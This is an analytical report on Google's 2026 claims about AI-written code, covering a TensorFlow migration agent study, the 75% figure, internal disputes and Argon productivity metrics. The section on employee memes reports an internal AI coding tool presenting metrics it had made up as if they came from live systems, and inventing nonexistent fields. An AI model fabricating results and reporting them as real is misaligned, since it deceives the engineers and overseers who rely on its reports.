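| Average | | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

All the migrated code built successfully, even the plain agent's versions of large_1, which contained only 9% of what they needed on average, so a successful build is almost no evidence that a migration is complete. The plain agent usually got a model's architecture right but left out loss functions, metrics and rules for weighting training examples.

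The full system scored higher than the plain agent on every model, and almost twice as high on average. Its lead over each of the other configurations was statistically significant (*p* < 0.02). On the two small models alone, its lead over the plain agent could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.07). Together, the agents also take three to five times as long as a single one, so they may not be worth the extra computing for a small model.

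Adding the planner and orchestrator made the biggest difference, raising the average from 0.36 to 0.78 with the same playbooks. The YouTube playbook raised the average from 0.59 to 0.78 in the system with three types of agent, but giving all the playbooks to a single agent did not help. Nikolov and colleagues think the extra instructions, about 3,000 lines, overwhelmed it. In the full system, the orchestrator passes on only what a task requires. A company copying this approach should probably not start by writing longer prompts.

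On the two largest models, the full system scored only 0.65 and 0.59, though these models also take people the longest to migrate. If the judge was right, engineers would have had to add more than a third of the required elements themselves. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote and judged the code, so it may have marked its own typical mistakes as correct. Experts who inspected the migrated models concluded that the scores were sound, but the paper does not report how often they disagreed with the judge on individual items.

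### Complete but not necessarily correct

Nikolov and colleagues state that a perfect checklist score would not guarantee correct code. For example, if an item asks for batch normalization, a layer with the wrong ε still passes.

A stricter test would give the old and new models the same weights and inputs and compare their outputs. The team used such tests on the open-source models but decided against making them the main score for YouTube's models. Copying the weights across can be as difficult as the migration itself, and a standard test only works if the new model's functions and layers have the expected names. Small numerical differences are also unavoidable, because the frameworks do some calculations differently. The coders still write and run such comparisons as they work, and even those that don't fully pass help catch errors such as data of the wrong shape.

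The first quality checks Rogers and Ranganathan describe are numerical ones, in which the system uses gradient ascent to find the largest error between each old layer and its replacement. Gradient ascent starts from some input, calculates how a slight change to each number in it would affect the error, adjusts the input to increase the error, and repeats. In the batch-normalization example, it could find the low-variance inputs for which the wrong ε matters, which a test on a few random inputs might miss.

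This is a good method, but it doesn't prove equivalence, although Rogers and Ranganathan suggest it does. The search can get stuck at an input where the error is larger than at neighboring inputs but not the largest overall. Even if each layer matches, the layers can be connected wrongly. The March paper does not mention gradient ascent, so Google may have added it later. Neither publication reports how large the errors were in the YouTube models.

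Studies of moving models to JAX from PyTorch, Meta's framework, show that migrated code can be complete and still compute the wrong thing. In *Agentic Framework for Deep Learning workload migration via In-Context Learning*, Liang, Ingram and colleagues (2026) tested another of Google's systems on ten open-source repositories. Human evaluators rated nine of the migrations 100% complete, but numerical equivalence was 100% for only four of the ten and as low as 57% for one.

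Liang and colleagues also tested 11 smaller modules. When the agent could debug its code but had no recorded outputs from the original to compare it with, 8 modules compiled, 6 produced data of the right shape and only 3 produced the right numbers. With recorded outputs and a few worked examples, 10 of the 11 were right. The reliability of the self-correcting loop in Google's TensorFlow system therefore depends on the quality of the tests its coders write.

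*T2J-BENCH* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 combinations of coding agents and models on 63 whole repositories and compared the resulting code's behavior with that of the originals. The best combination, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, passed 93% of the structural checks but scored only 0.67 out of 1 for numerical similarity. A second round made its code worse on 22 of the 63 tasks. Under a different procedure that required the agents to compare their code with the original throughout, the second round made the code worse on only 2 tasks.

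These agents had three hours per task and no engineer to help them, whereas experts at Google review and repair the migrated models, so the error rates can't be applied to YouTube's models. But errors like these could easily survive the review if an expert judges a model by whether it looks complete.

### The two timed models

Nikolov and colleagues report the time for two models that people had also migrated by hand:

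| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lines in main file | 600 | 4,000 |
| Lines in dependencies | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| Layers | 15 | 250 |
| Metrics | 50 | 300 |
| By hand | about 16 hours | about 32 hours |
| With the agents | about 2 hours | about 5 hours |
| Speedup | 8 times | 6.4 times |

The shorter times include the expert's review and repairs, up to the point where the model was trainable and as good as the hand-made version. This makes the comparison much fairer than one that stops timing when the agents finish, because fixing any omissions the expert found would have added to the system's time. It is less clear whether the times also include the agents' own running time, since the paper's text describes the expert's time but the column is headed "AI plus Review & Fix".

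Rounding matters with numbers this small. If "about 2 hours" means anything from 1.5 to 2.5, the speedup for model 1 is between 6.4 and 10.7. For model 2, a range of 4.5 to 5.5 hours gives a speedup between 5.8 and 7.1. The manual times are exactly two and four eight-hour days, which suggests that someone remembered them in days rather than timing the work. Still, Pichai's figure of six is a cautious summary of these two results, since the speedup was 8 for model 1 and 6.9 for the two models together, which took 48 hours by hand and 7 with the agents.

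The sixfold figure does not apply to all models. Experts estimated a speedup of only 1.7 times for the small open-source ones, because people can already migrate these quickly and reading the AI's code takes a certain minimum of time. Nikolov and colleagues conclude that the gain is largest for medium-sized models. That is plausible, but two timed models are too few to establish it.

A more serious concern is that the two timed models may be the same two used to create the YouTube playbook. Nikolov and colleagues don't say whether they are. Their sizes show that neither was among the six models in the quality test. The team needed models that people had already migrated, expected to find only a handful, and had used two of them for the playbook. If the timed models are the same two, the agents had instructions drawn from the completed migrations of those models, and the times are too favorable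 for models that nobody has migrated yet.

The time spent on model 2 gives some reason to suspect this. The two large models in the quality test were 62% complete on average. If model 2 had been equally complete, and the missing 38% had taken a proportional share of the manual work, the expert would have needed 12 hours for the additions alone, but the whole job took 5 hours. Perhaps the missing parts were quick to write, as many metrics are. If not, model 2 must have been more complete than those two models.

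Other details favor the system. The experts who migrated the two models by hand wrote no unit tests, while the agents always do. If writing tests for model 2 would have taken a person another day, the fair comparison is 40 hours by hand against 5 with the system, which is 8 times faster. Reviewing a migrated model also arguably takes less expertise than migrating one, which matters if few people at Google know both frameworks well. The results are also from Gemini 3 Pro, which Google has since improved on.

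Pichai compared the migration's speed with what Google could have done "a year ago", while the paper compares it with purely manual work. Free Press Journal's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* gives the baseline as a year ago "with engineers alone", which matches the paper's. But Google's engineers were already using code completion in April 2025. If the AI tools of that time would have made manual migration 10% faster, the speedup for model 2 would fall from 6.4 to 5.8, which is still about six.

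The phrase "completed the migration" is more misleading. In March, thousands of models still needed migrating, and many of those the agents had rewritten were not yet in use. The experts were six to eight times faster at completing the code of two models.

### From hours of coding to a whole project

Rogers and Ranganathan write that the system turns "several SWE-months" (months of a software engineer's time) into a few weeks. The longest manual migration in the paper's table took 32 hours, less than one week. These can't be measurements of the same thing, even though Rogers and Ranganathan cite the table's 6.4 to 8 times speedup in the sentence just before their claim about months.

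The months are probably closer to what a full migration takes. Nikolov and colleagues estimate hundreds of engineer-years for thousands of models, which implies the same. If that means 300 engineer-years for 3,000 models, each model takes a tenth of a year, or 180 hours at 1,800 working hours a year. That is almost six times as long as model 2 took by hand. Some models are surely harder than model 2, but it was already larger than any in the quality test, so the table probably leaves out most of the work.

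Nikolov and colleagues say the migration involves more than translating code. Some models rely on undocumented quirks of TensorFlow. After the migration, training may become unstable or the model may respond more slowly, and engineers have to find out why. Nikolov and colleagues call this a "debugging tax" and leave agents that could help with it to future work. They also acknowledge that they have not accounted for subtle errors that might appear once the models are in use, and expect a more precise measure of the time saved after Google has deployed many of them.

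If coding makes up a fraction *c* of a project and becomes *g* times faster while everything else takes as long as before, the whole project becomes

1/(1 − *c* + *c*/*g*)

times faster. As an illustration, suppose that coding model 2 was half of a 64-hour project. The agents cut the coding from 32 hours to 5, but the other 32 hours remain. The project takes 37 hours, so it is 1.7 times faster. If errors in the AI's code add 8 hours of debugging, it takes 45 hours and is only 1.4 times faster. For the whole project to become six times faster with *g* = 6.4, coding would have to be 99% of it.

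LinkedIn has an estimate for something closer to a whole project. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that move the company's models to PyTorch from TensorFlow and from XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees. LinkedIn's engineering teams estimate that a migration used to take eight weeks and now takes two, a fourfold speedup. These figures are calendar time rather than hours of work. They include the time until the new model performs comparably to the old one on stored data, but not the time to connect it to the live service and test it on users.

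LinkedIn's figures are also estimates, but its test of quality is harder to pass than a checklist. Of 115 runs, 92 completed code generation and full-scale training, and 77 of those (67% of all runs) produced a model that met the quality requirements. A typical successful run took 2.4 days from start to finished model, including an engineer's review. The two weeks must therefore include much work outside that process.

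If only coding became 6.4 times faster, it would have to account for 89% of the project's original time to make the whole project four times faster. That share seems too high for work that includes training and evaluating models, so LinkedIn's estimate probably also reflects what its agents do after the code is written, when they set up and run the full-scale training and evaluate the result. Pichai said in his keynote that Google was also extending its approach to experiments, testing and evaluation.

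## April to July 2026: disagreement over how well AI coding worked at Google

On 13 April 2026, nine days before Pichai announced the 75% figure, the programmer Steve Yegge wrote on X that Google's engineers had adopted AI about as much as engineers at John Deere, the tractor company. He claimed that at most companies, 20% of engineers used coding agents heavily, 20% refused to use AI, and 60% still relied on chat-style tools such as the code editor Cursor. He said Google had the same split, citing a friend who had been a technical director there for about 20 years. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reproduced the post and some of the replies.

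Yegge blamed an industry-wide hiring freeze. He argued that few engineers had changed jobs in 18 months, so nobody was coming in from outside to tell Google how far behind it was. His friend also argued that some engineers couldn't use Anthropic's Claude Code because it was "the enemy", and that Gemini wasn't yet good enough for the most advanced agentic work, according to VentureBeat's *Google leaders including Demis Hassabis push back on claim*. The post had 1.9 million views by the next day, partly because Yegge had worked at Google for about 13 years and was well known for criticizing it.

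Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, called the post "completely false and just pure clickbait". Addy Osmani, a director at Google Cloud AI, replied on Google's behalf, "Over 40K SWEs [software engineers] use agentic coding weekly here". He added that these engineers had their own versions of Google's agent products, custom models and teams of virtual engineers. Jaana Dogan, a Google engineer, wrote that everyone she worked with used Antigravity constantly, and Paige Bailey of DeepMind said that teams had agents running around the clock.

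### What each side's evidence was

Yegge's claim about Google rested on one conversation with a director who had worked there for 20 years. In a talk on IT Revolution's site, Yegge explained that the comparison with John Deere rested on what someone called Amy had told him about that company, and he hedged it with "as far as I can tell". The director may well have seen internal adoption data, but the split he passed on consists of the same round numbers Yegge gives for the whole industry, which looks more like an impression than a count.

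Osmani's number presumably comes from a count, but people outside Google can't inspect it, and he didn't define "use agentic coding". An engineer who gives an agent one small task in a week may count the same as one who runs five agents all week. Osmani also left out the total number of engineers. If Google has 50,000, as assumed earlier, 80% of them used agents weekly, and the remaining 20% is the same size as Yegge's group of refusers. If it has 80,000, only half used agents weekly.

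The two claims are therefore closer than the tone of the argument suggests. Of 50,000 engineers, 10,000 could have used agents heavily, 30,000 occasionally, and 10,000 never. Osmani would then be right that 40,000 used agents, and Yegge would be roughly right about the split if he put occasional users in his middle group. He seems to think of adoption that way. VentureBeat reports that he replied to Hassabis by saying that token usage and the replacement of older habits were better tests, and offered to retract his criticism if Google's engineers met that standard.

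The three trillion tokens a day that Pichai reported a month later are only a partial answer to Yegge, because the total could come from most engineers using agents heavily or from a minority using enormous numbers of tokens. Dogan had already said that nobody should take tokens seriously as a measure of productivity.

On 20 April Yegge wrote that Google employees from several parts of the company had contacted him anonymously and broadly confirmed his account. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who agree with a controversial post are more likely to write to its author privately. His claim had also changed. His first post had treated Google engineering as a whole, but Business Insider's *The drama between a software engineering veteran and Google is heating up* described him as alleging a large gap between DeepMind and the rest of Google. If the gap was real, Hassabis could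 have been describing his own laboratory accurately while Yegge's friend described a different part of the company.

### Claude Code at DeepMind

There is better evidence that Google employees had access to different tools. Business Insider's *A new fault line has emerged inside Google*, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that some DeepMind employees had recently received access to Claude for coding, while Google allowed most of its staff to use only its internal Gemini tools. The difference was causing tension because Google was pressing the same staff to use more AI. Engineers said Claude was better than the internal tools in some cases, according to Particle News' summary of this reporting, *Google's AI Tool Divide Exposes Tensions as Leaders Reject Lag Claim*.

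In a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026), three former employees said that the DeepMind teams using Claude Code included some that worked on the Gemini model, on internal applications and on open-source models. Google banned most employees from using Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, because of security concerns. A former employee said that people could request an exception if they had a business case.

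Osmani had said in his reply that Google's engineers could "even use" Anthropic's models on Vertex, Google Cloud's platform for AI models. This is compatible with the ban, because Claude Code is a program that runs a Claude model, and Google may have been more comfortable with the model on its own cloud than with a competitor's program. Osmani didn't say how many engineers had this access or what they could use it for.

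People building Gemini chose a rival's product, which is fairly strong evidence that Gemini was worse at coding, at least for some of their work. They knew Gemini well, could presumably use any version of it, and had strong professional reasons to prefer it. Android Authority, citing The Information, reported that DeepMind engineers considered Anthropic's latest coding models better than Google's and that Google was forming a "strike team" to catch up. Sebastian Borgeaud, who had previously led the first stage of training for DeepMind's models, ran the team, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin was involved. Brin wrote in a leaked memo that "we must urgently bridge the gap", which TechRadar quoted in its headline.

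These reports rely mostly on small groups of anonymous sources, and the groups may overlap, so the three news outlets' reports aren't three independent confirmations. Still, Google's own reorganization also suggests there was a gap, since the company had little reason to set up a team to close one it didn't believe existed.

There is less evidence about how well Gemini performed on ordinary Google code. Claude Code works well on open-source projects partly because they use public tools that appear in any model's training data. Google's main repository has its own build system, libraries and conventions, so a Gemini model trained on that code could have an advantage there. But TechRadar describes improving Gemini's work with Google's own code as the apparent priority, so Gemini was probably performing less well than Google wanted there too.

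The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by* suggested that DeepMind staff could use Claude Code because Google hadn't built "a real alternative". That goes too far if tens of thousands of engineers were already using Google's own agents every week. Engineers could have found those agents useful and still thought Claude Code was better.

The Star also reported problems unrelated to model quality. Engineers who tried to use the internal tools often ran into capacity limits because teams were competing for computing power. Some engineers were struggling to adopt AI coding at all. Former employees described a conflict between AI researchers who wanted to move quickly and senior engineers with exacting standards for code. A Google spokesperson responded that the company had seen "tremendous adoption" of its internal coding tools. Google was planning to combine those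 tools under Antigravity.

### Complaints on Google's meme board

The most specific complaints came from Memegen, an internal message board where Google employees post jokes. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* (2026), published on 4 June, described several of these memes and recreated the images to protect its sources.

One meme from 14 May showed an exchange with Jetski, an internal AI coding tool. An employee had asked where the metrics in a report came from, and Jetski answered that they were "simulated by the secondary sub-agent" rather than taken from live systems, meaning an agent had made them up. The meme received more than 400 upvotes. Another, with more than 50, contrasted the AI in Google's stage presentations, which could write an operating system, with the AI its creator used, which "invents fake proto fields". Proto fields are the named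 items in protocol buffers, a format Google's programs use to exchange data.

A reference to a nonexistent field usually makes the build fail, so the mistake wastes time but seldom reaches the code base. Compilers don't check the numbers in a report, however, and the employee caught the invented metrics by asking about them.

A third meme, with more than 160 upvotes, showed an engineer happily "vibe coding" (having AI write code without examining it closely) while the people reviewing the resulting huge changes looked miserable. One employee told 404 Media that AI had relieved the bottleneck in writing code but created bottlenecks everywhere else, including tests, builds, human review and the version control system. He said many colleagues had concluded that Google's engineering culture was "built to be stable and intentionally slow". The JUnit migration team had already run into the same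 bottleneck in code review.

The same employee described pressure to "inflate counter factual metrics", meaning estimates of how long a project would have taken without AI. He said he could easily have AI generate 100 separate tasks, but finishing the job still required human intervention and took as long as ever. His account is more relevant to Google's claims about speed than to the 75% figure. The time savings reported for the earlier migrations were mostly engineers' estimates, which are easy to inflate under pressure, but his account covers only his own team and doesn't show that anyone inflated those estimates.

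Another employee complained about priorities, saying that managers had canceled a testing project after long discussions and moved the employee to one involving agents. The employee felt burnt out by the constant changes and was applying for other jobs.

It is unclear how many people share these complaints. The reporter had seen dozens of memes critical of AI, and an employee estimated that colleagues had posted from the high hundreds to thousands in the past year. The most popular one described in the article received votes equal to about 1% of Osmani's 40,000 weekly users, and some of the voters may not have been engineers. Many people who agree with a meme never vote on it, but failures are also overrepresented on a joke board because few people make memes about tools that worked. The article is good evidence that these problems occurred and that hundreds of employees recognized them,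 but it doesn't show how often they occurred.

Google's spokesperson told 404 Media that the company encourages engineers to test and criticize its internal tools and uses their feedback to improve them. The spokesperson also said "it's critical that we maintain humans in the loop". Willison (2026) noted that, after publication, Google asked the site to use a slightly different version of the statement that omitted this phrase. The deletion is awkward because Pichai had said that engineers approved the AI-generated code counted in the 75%, but it is weak evidence that Google changed its review rules.

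### Pichai's concession in July

Google's next flagship model was late by then. The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule* summarized another Bloomberg report, based on accounts from ten current and former employees. According to the report, the new Gemini Pro had fallen short of internal coding goals, and Google had changed the training data to improve the model's coding, with disappointing results. Former employees also said some engineers still believed people should write the important code themselves.

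On Alphabet's earnings call of 22 July 2026, analysts asked why the model had slipped and whether Google had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters*, reported that Pichai defended Google's models as still leading in many respects, but said Google needed to improve in some areas and "coding and agentic coding is an example of that". According to The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building much larger*, he added that the teams were "very, very focused on it". He also said the next generation of models would need a much larger base model, and that Google had begun training one, Gemini 4. A summary in StatementDog's bilingual transcript, *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), mentions a counterexample from the same answer, large gains by the new Gemini 3.6 Flash on the coding benchmark DeepSWE.

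Pichai's criticism is the most credible, because he had the strongest reason to deny the problem. It agrees with what anonymous employees had been saying since April and makes Hassabis's flat dismissal of Yegge less convincing, at least on the quality of the tools. But Pichai was comparing Google with its competitors, and he didn't say Gemini was too weak to be useful to Google's engineers.

His prepared remarks on the same call were enthusiastic about coding inside the company. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, said that Antigravity had "completely accelerated how we build internally". He said a team working on the Chrome browser was "on track" to finish a two-year job in three months by having models refactor the code (reorganize it without changing what it does). That was a forecast, and refactoring suits AI for the same reasons migration does. A team could achieve this speedup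 even with the third-best model available. The concession also predates Gemini 4 Argon, for which Google reported results in October.

### Which accounts contradict the 75%

Yegge's is the only account that comes close to contradicting the figure, and whether it does depends on how much code each group of engineers writes. Take 100 engineers with his split. Suppose that the 20 refusers and the 60 chat users each submit one unit of code, that AI writes a share *m* of the chat users' code, and that each of the 20 agent users submits *k* units, all written by AI. AI's share of the total is then

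(60*m* + 20*k*) / (80 + 20*k*),

and this equals 75% when *k* = 12(1 − *m*).

| AI's share of chat users' code | Code per agent user, against other engineers | Agent users' part of all code |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30% | 8.4 times | 68% |
| 50% | 6 times | 60% |
| 75% | 3 times | 43% |

If everyone wrote the same amount and *m* were 30%, AI's total share would be only 38%, so either Yegge or Pichai would have to be wrong. Both can be right if output is very uneven. A factor of six or eight is large but possible. Anthropic says its typical engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024, and one Google engineer running a migration can submit far more than a colleague designing a new product. Google's heavy users would still have needed to submit a remarkable number of lines, so Yegge's split is probably too pessimistic if the 75% is right.

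Osmani's number implies something similar. If 40,000 of 50,000 engineers used agents weekly, everyone wrote the same amount of code, and AI supplied 28.7% of the other engineers' code through completion, then AI must have written about 87% of the weekly users' code for the total to reach 75%. That is possible, but very unlikely if many of them gave an agent only one task a week. So even by Google's account, either engineers used AI very heavily or a minority of them produced a disproportionate amount of the code.

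The reports about Claude Code are compatible with the 75% figure. The share measures how much code AI wrote, and a second-best model can write most of a company's code if engineers keep assigning it work. Pichai also credited "AI" in general, so code that DeepMind's engineers wrote with Claude might count too, though probably too few people used it to change the total much. The capacity limits are also compatible with the figure. They would have lowered the share, but they also show that engineers wanted more AI than Google could supply.

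The complaints on Memegen fit a high share better than a low one, since reviewers would have less reason to complain about huge AI-written changes if AI wrote little of the code. The 75% figure is also compatible with heavy correction. An engineer's instructions to an agent don't count as code, even if they take longer to write than the change itself would have. If engineers instead correct the code by hand and Google counts what they submit, the share would be 75% when agents draft all the code and engineers rewrite a quarter of it.

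These accounts undermine the impression that a typical Google engineer now has AI write three quarters of their code. In the first row of the table, the company's share is 75%, but the median engineer's is 30%. Google hasn't published a median or any other figure for how the share varies among its engineers.

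## October 2026: new measures at Google and an audit of AI research

In October 2026 Alex Kantrowitz, host of the Big Technology Podcast, asked Pichai to update the 25% figure from two years earlier. Pichai gave no new percentage. *Almost 25 Trillion Tokens in 72 Hours* (Dominguez, 2026) quotes him as calling the number "like meaningless" because AI now deeply influences every part of the code that Google touches. He said Google tracked newer metrics instead, and gave results from its engineers' first four weeks with Gemini 4 Argon, the company's new flagship model. Rollbacks had fallen by about a third, and engineers had apparently submitted about 30% more changes.

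The 30% is the less reliable figure because it depends on a garbled word. *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, an article by 龙 for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports a 30% rise in Google's internal "code sales". Google doesn't sell its internal code, but "CLs", short for changelists, sounds like "sales" when said quickly, so Pichai was probably talking about submitted changes. Fraga writes that Google now tracks productivity and quality, and changes and rollbacks would be obvious measures of these. Dominguez gives the rollback figure but not the 30%.

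Both Dominguez and 龙 count the four weeks from Argon's launch, which can't be right if they mean the public launch. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, DeepMind's new head, Kavukcuoglu (2026), announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon". *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) dates the first Gemini 4 release to 13 October, and Fraga was writing about the interview nine days later, on 22 October. The four weeks must have begun when Google gave Argon to its own engineers, no later than 24 September.

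### A percentage close to its ceiling

The share of AI-generated code had become less useful as a measure. According to figures Faisal cites from Google's safety report on Argon, AI was writing more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, and the proportion of code changes with heavy AI input had risen from about 44% in April to 91% in September. That proportion can rise by only nine more percentage points, however much the models improve.

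But Google was still counting, since it published both figures in the same month that Pichai called the percentage meaningless. "Influenced by AI" is also a broader category than "generated by AI", because it includes code that engineers typed themselves after asking a chat assistant for advice.

In April, Pichai said AI generated 75% of all new code at Google, yet fewer than half of DeepMind's changes that month had heavy AI input. If AI wrote all the code in those changes and none in the others, they must have been 3.8 times as long as the others on average for AI's share of the lab's code to reach 75%. That is possible, because agents tend to write longer changes. Alternatively, DeepMind may have used AI less than the rest of Google did, which would be surprising because it has the widest choice of tools in the company.

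### Thirty percent more changes

Unlike the share of AI-generated code, the number of submitted changes gives an idea of output. It also reflects the bottleneck Google's engineers had been complaining about, code review, because each submitted change has normally passed it. If engineers submitted 30% more changes, their colleagues approved 30% more, and must have reviewed faster, spent more time on reviews or read less carefully.

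Changes vary in size, so 30% more changes doesn't necessarily mean 30% more code. If the average change shrinks by 23%, 30% more changes contain about as much code as before. Google has long encouraged its engineers to keep changes small, and an agent can split its work into pieces in seconds, a chore that people often skip. Engineers who know that their managers count changes have another reason to ask agents to split their work. But if agents' changes are longer than the ones they replace, the 30% figure understates the growth in code.

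Google's total may also include edits by automated systems. Dominguez writes that engineers used Argon on complex projects, some touching millions of lines. Rewriting a million lines in 200-line changes takes 5,000 changes. Google's code base received about 40,000 changes per working day in early 2015. At that volume, a 30% rise over four weeks would mean 240,000 extra changes, or 48 projects of that size. Today's volume is presumably higher, so a few large migrations can't explain the increase.

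However, a general growth in automated edits could explain it. Automated systems submitted 24,000 of the 40,000 daily changes in 2015. If they had submitted 50% more while people submitted the same number, the total would have risen by 30%. An agent that runs a script over the whole code base also makes it harder to distinguish automated changes from those made by people.

The 30% increase isn't comparable to the 10% gain in velocity that Google estimated in June 2025, because code changes vary in how much work they involve and the 30% comes on top of whatever the older AI tools had already contributed.

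### A third fewer rollbacks

Rollbacks provide a check on quality. If Argon had raised output by overwhelming reviewers with plausible mistakes, engineers should soon have been undoing more changes, but rollbacks fell. Pichai took the drop to mean that people were writing better code and writing it more productively.

The size of the improvement depends on a detail that the two accounts of the interview tell differently. Dominguez describes a decrease of a third in rollbacks, while 龙 describes a decrease of a third in the rollback rate, meaning the proportion of changes that engineers undo. With 30% more changes, these are quite different results. In this invented example, engineers start with 10,000 changes and undo 300 of them:

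| Invented data | Before | Number of rollbacks falls by a third | Rate falls by a third | Engineers only add 3,000 trivial changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Submitted changes | 10,000 | 13,000 | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| Rollbacks | 300 | 200 | 260 | 300 |
| Rollback rate | 3.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

If Dominguez is right, the rate fell by almost half. If 龙 is right, the number of rollbacks fell by only 13%.

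In the last column, engineers do the same work as before with the same number of failures, and also submit 3,000 changes too simple to go wrong, such as corrected comments. The failure rate falls by 23% although nothing has become more reliable. Extra easy changes could therefore account for most of a one-third drop in the failure rate, but not for any drop in the number of failures.

Engineers can also leave a faulty change in place and submit a repair. Agents make this more attractive because they can often write the repair in minutes. Suppose a change breaks a feature and an engineer has an agent fix it in three further changes. Google would record four submissions and no rollback, so both of Pichai's measures would look better than if the first change had been correct. Google could test for this by counting how often engineers edit the same lines again within a few weeks.

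Rollbacks also come some time after the changes they reverse. If every faulty change took nine days to cause trouble, then by the end of the four weeks Google would have seen rollbacks only for changes from the first 19 days, or 68% of the period. Compared with an earlier month whose rollbacks had all come in, this would look like a drop of about a third, even if the code had not improved.

Google avoids this problem if it counts the rollbacks that happened during the four weeks. But in the same example, the rollbacks of the first nine days would undo code from before Argon's arrival, so the real improvement would be larger than the reported one. The delay probably matters less than in this example, because Google's systems automatically undo changes that break many builds, often soon after submission. But errors like the wrong shift in the toy shop, which shows up only with very large identifiers,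 can go unnoticed for months.

A rollback count also gives the same weight to every failure, whether a misplaced button or an hour-long service outage. Serious failures could have increased even as rollbacks fell by a third, though there is no sign that they did.

### Before and after

Pichai compared engineers' work before and after they got Argon, and neither account of the interview mentions a control group. Other changes between the two periods could therefore have contributed to the gain. If the earlier period included August and a tenth of the engineers were on holiday, their return alone would raise submissions by 11%. Engineers had complained in the spring about a shortage of computing power for the internal tools. If Google added computing power along with the new model, some of the gain came from that. Engineers may also have saved up tasks for a model they knew was coming.

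Google could have run a better test by giving Argon to a randomly chosen half of its engineers for a month. It had already used randomly assigned groups to test an improvement to code completion. Few companies would want to withhold their best model from half their staff, and the trial would have been imperfect because engineers without Argon would still have reviewed code that their colleagues wrote with it. But it would have ruled out the holidays and most of the other alternative explanations.

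Even so, Argon probably made a real difference. With tens of thousands of engineers, 30% is far too much for random variation, and the most obvious ways of inflating the number of changes, such as careless review, should have increased rollbacks. 龙 also quotes Pichai as saying that Argon solved problems for Google's developers that earlier models could not. How much of the 30% and the one third is due to the model is unknown, and four weeks is too short to tell whether the gain will last.

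### Google's assessment of AI research

In the same month, Google also reported on whether AI was speeding up the development of AI, in the chapter on loss of control in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). If each model helps to build the next one sooner, capabilities may grow faster than people can test them or develop safeguards. A company therefore has reason to track its own pace of research as well as what each model can do.

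Google reports that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI is automating some components of this research while humans remain involved. "End-to-end" means the whole path from a research idea to a better model. A lab can write its experiments twice as fast without getting better models any sooner, which is roughly the situation Google's findings describe.

"No significant acceleration" is also a weaker statement than "no acceleration", because small speedups are easy to miss. Suppose a lab's models normally gain 10 points on some test in half a year, and the gain varies by 3 points either way by chance. If AI makes progress 20% faster, the gain rises to 12 points, which is well within the normal variation. The lab would need several years at the same pace, or a much larger effect, to be sure that progress had sped up.

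The finding appears to be Google's own judgement. The report has sections on independent external testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, but none for AI research. Google also has different incentives in a safety report than on a podcast. Investors like to hear that AI makes its engineers faster, but a finding that AI is greatly accelerating AI research would invite demands for stronger safeguards. These incentives don't make the finding wrong, and Google disclosed the steep rise in AI-assisted changes in the same report.

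### Why more AI-written code may not speed up research

That rise makes the finding surprising at first. Between April and September, the share of changes made without heavy AI input fell from 56% to 9%. If writing code were what held AI research back, a shift that large should have had an obvious effect.

But writing code is only one part of an experiment. Suppose a researcher takes 3 days to program an experiment, the training run takes 10 days and the analysis takes 2. If an agent cuts the programming to half a day, the whole cycle falls from 15 days to 12.5, and research becomes 1.2 times faster. Even if programming took no time, research would be only 1.25 times faster. The researcher could use the time saved to run more experiments in parallel, but each one needs chips.

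Google is short of computing power. According to 龙, Pichai said that every company now wishes it had twice the computing power it had planned for, and that Google's cloud business gives up short-term revenue to support frontier research. If the chips for experiments are already in use around the clock, agents that write experiments faster mostly make the queue longer. They can still help by making each experiment need less computing power. Pichai thinks some scarcity is good for researchers because it pushes them to find more efficient algorithms.

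AlphaEvolve shows how such savings shrink by the final result. In this Google system, Gemini writes programs, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the system builds on the best ones. Sina's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve made one matrix operation in Gemini's software 23% faster, which shortened training by about 1%, so the operation must have taken up only about 5% of the training time. Another of its programs, which schedules work in Google's data centers, freed 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Both savings are worth a great deal of money at Google's scale, but neither comes close to doubling the pace of research.

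Someone also has to decide which experiments are worth running, and AI is still much weaker at this than at programming. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a study for the research organization Epoch AI, tested whether agents could discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the published technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the published technique's improvement, even after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. These are early results for a single technique, and the agents tested predate the models released in November. Still, the agents could evidently program and run experiments, so they probably lacked a good enough idea.

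In a DeepMind podcast in November, the mathematician Hannah Fry put the same problem to Kavukcuoglu. She compared today's agents to climbers who are good at getting further up one mountain, and asked whether they could find a higher one. AI researchers did that when they moved from recurrent neural networks to the transformer. Sina reports that Kavukcuoglu thought AI could make such a shift but had not seen it happen.

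Research also takes time to reach a product. Kavukcuoglu said that at least a year of research goes into each generation of Gemini, and that the team had chosen the directions behind its recent models six or seven months earlier. In the spring, AI contributed heavily to fewer than half of the lab's changes. An assessment in October could hardly have captured the full effect of tools that most researchers had adopted over the summer. Google's finding may therefore have been correct in October but outdated soon afterwards.

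### Faster progress at DeepMind and Anthropic

Kavukcuoglu was more optimistic in a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November, crediting recursive self-improvement with DeepMind's recent gains and faster release schedule. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks.

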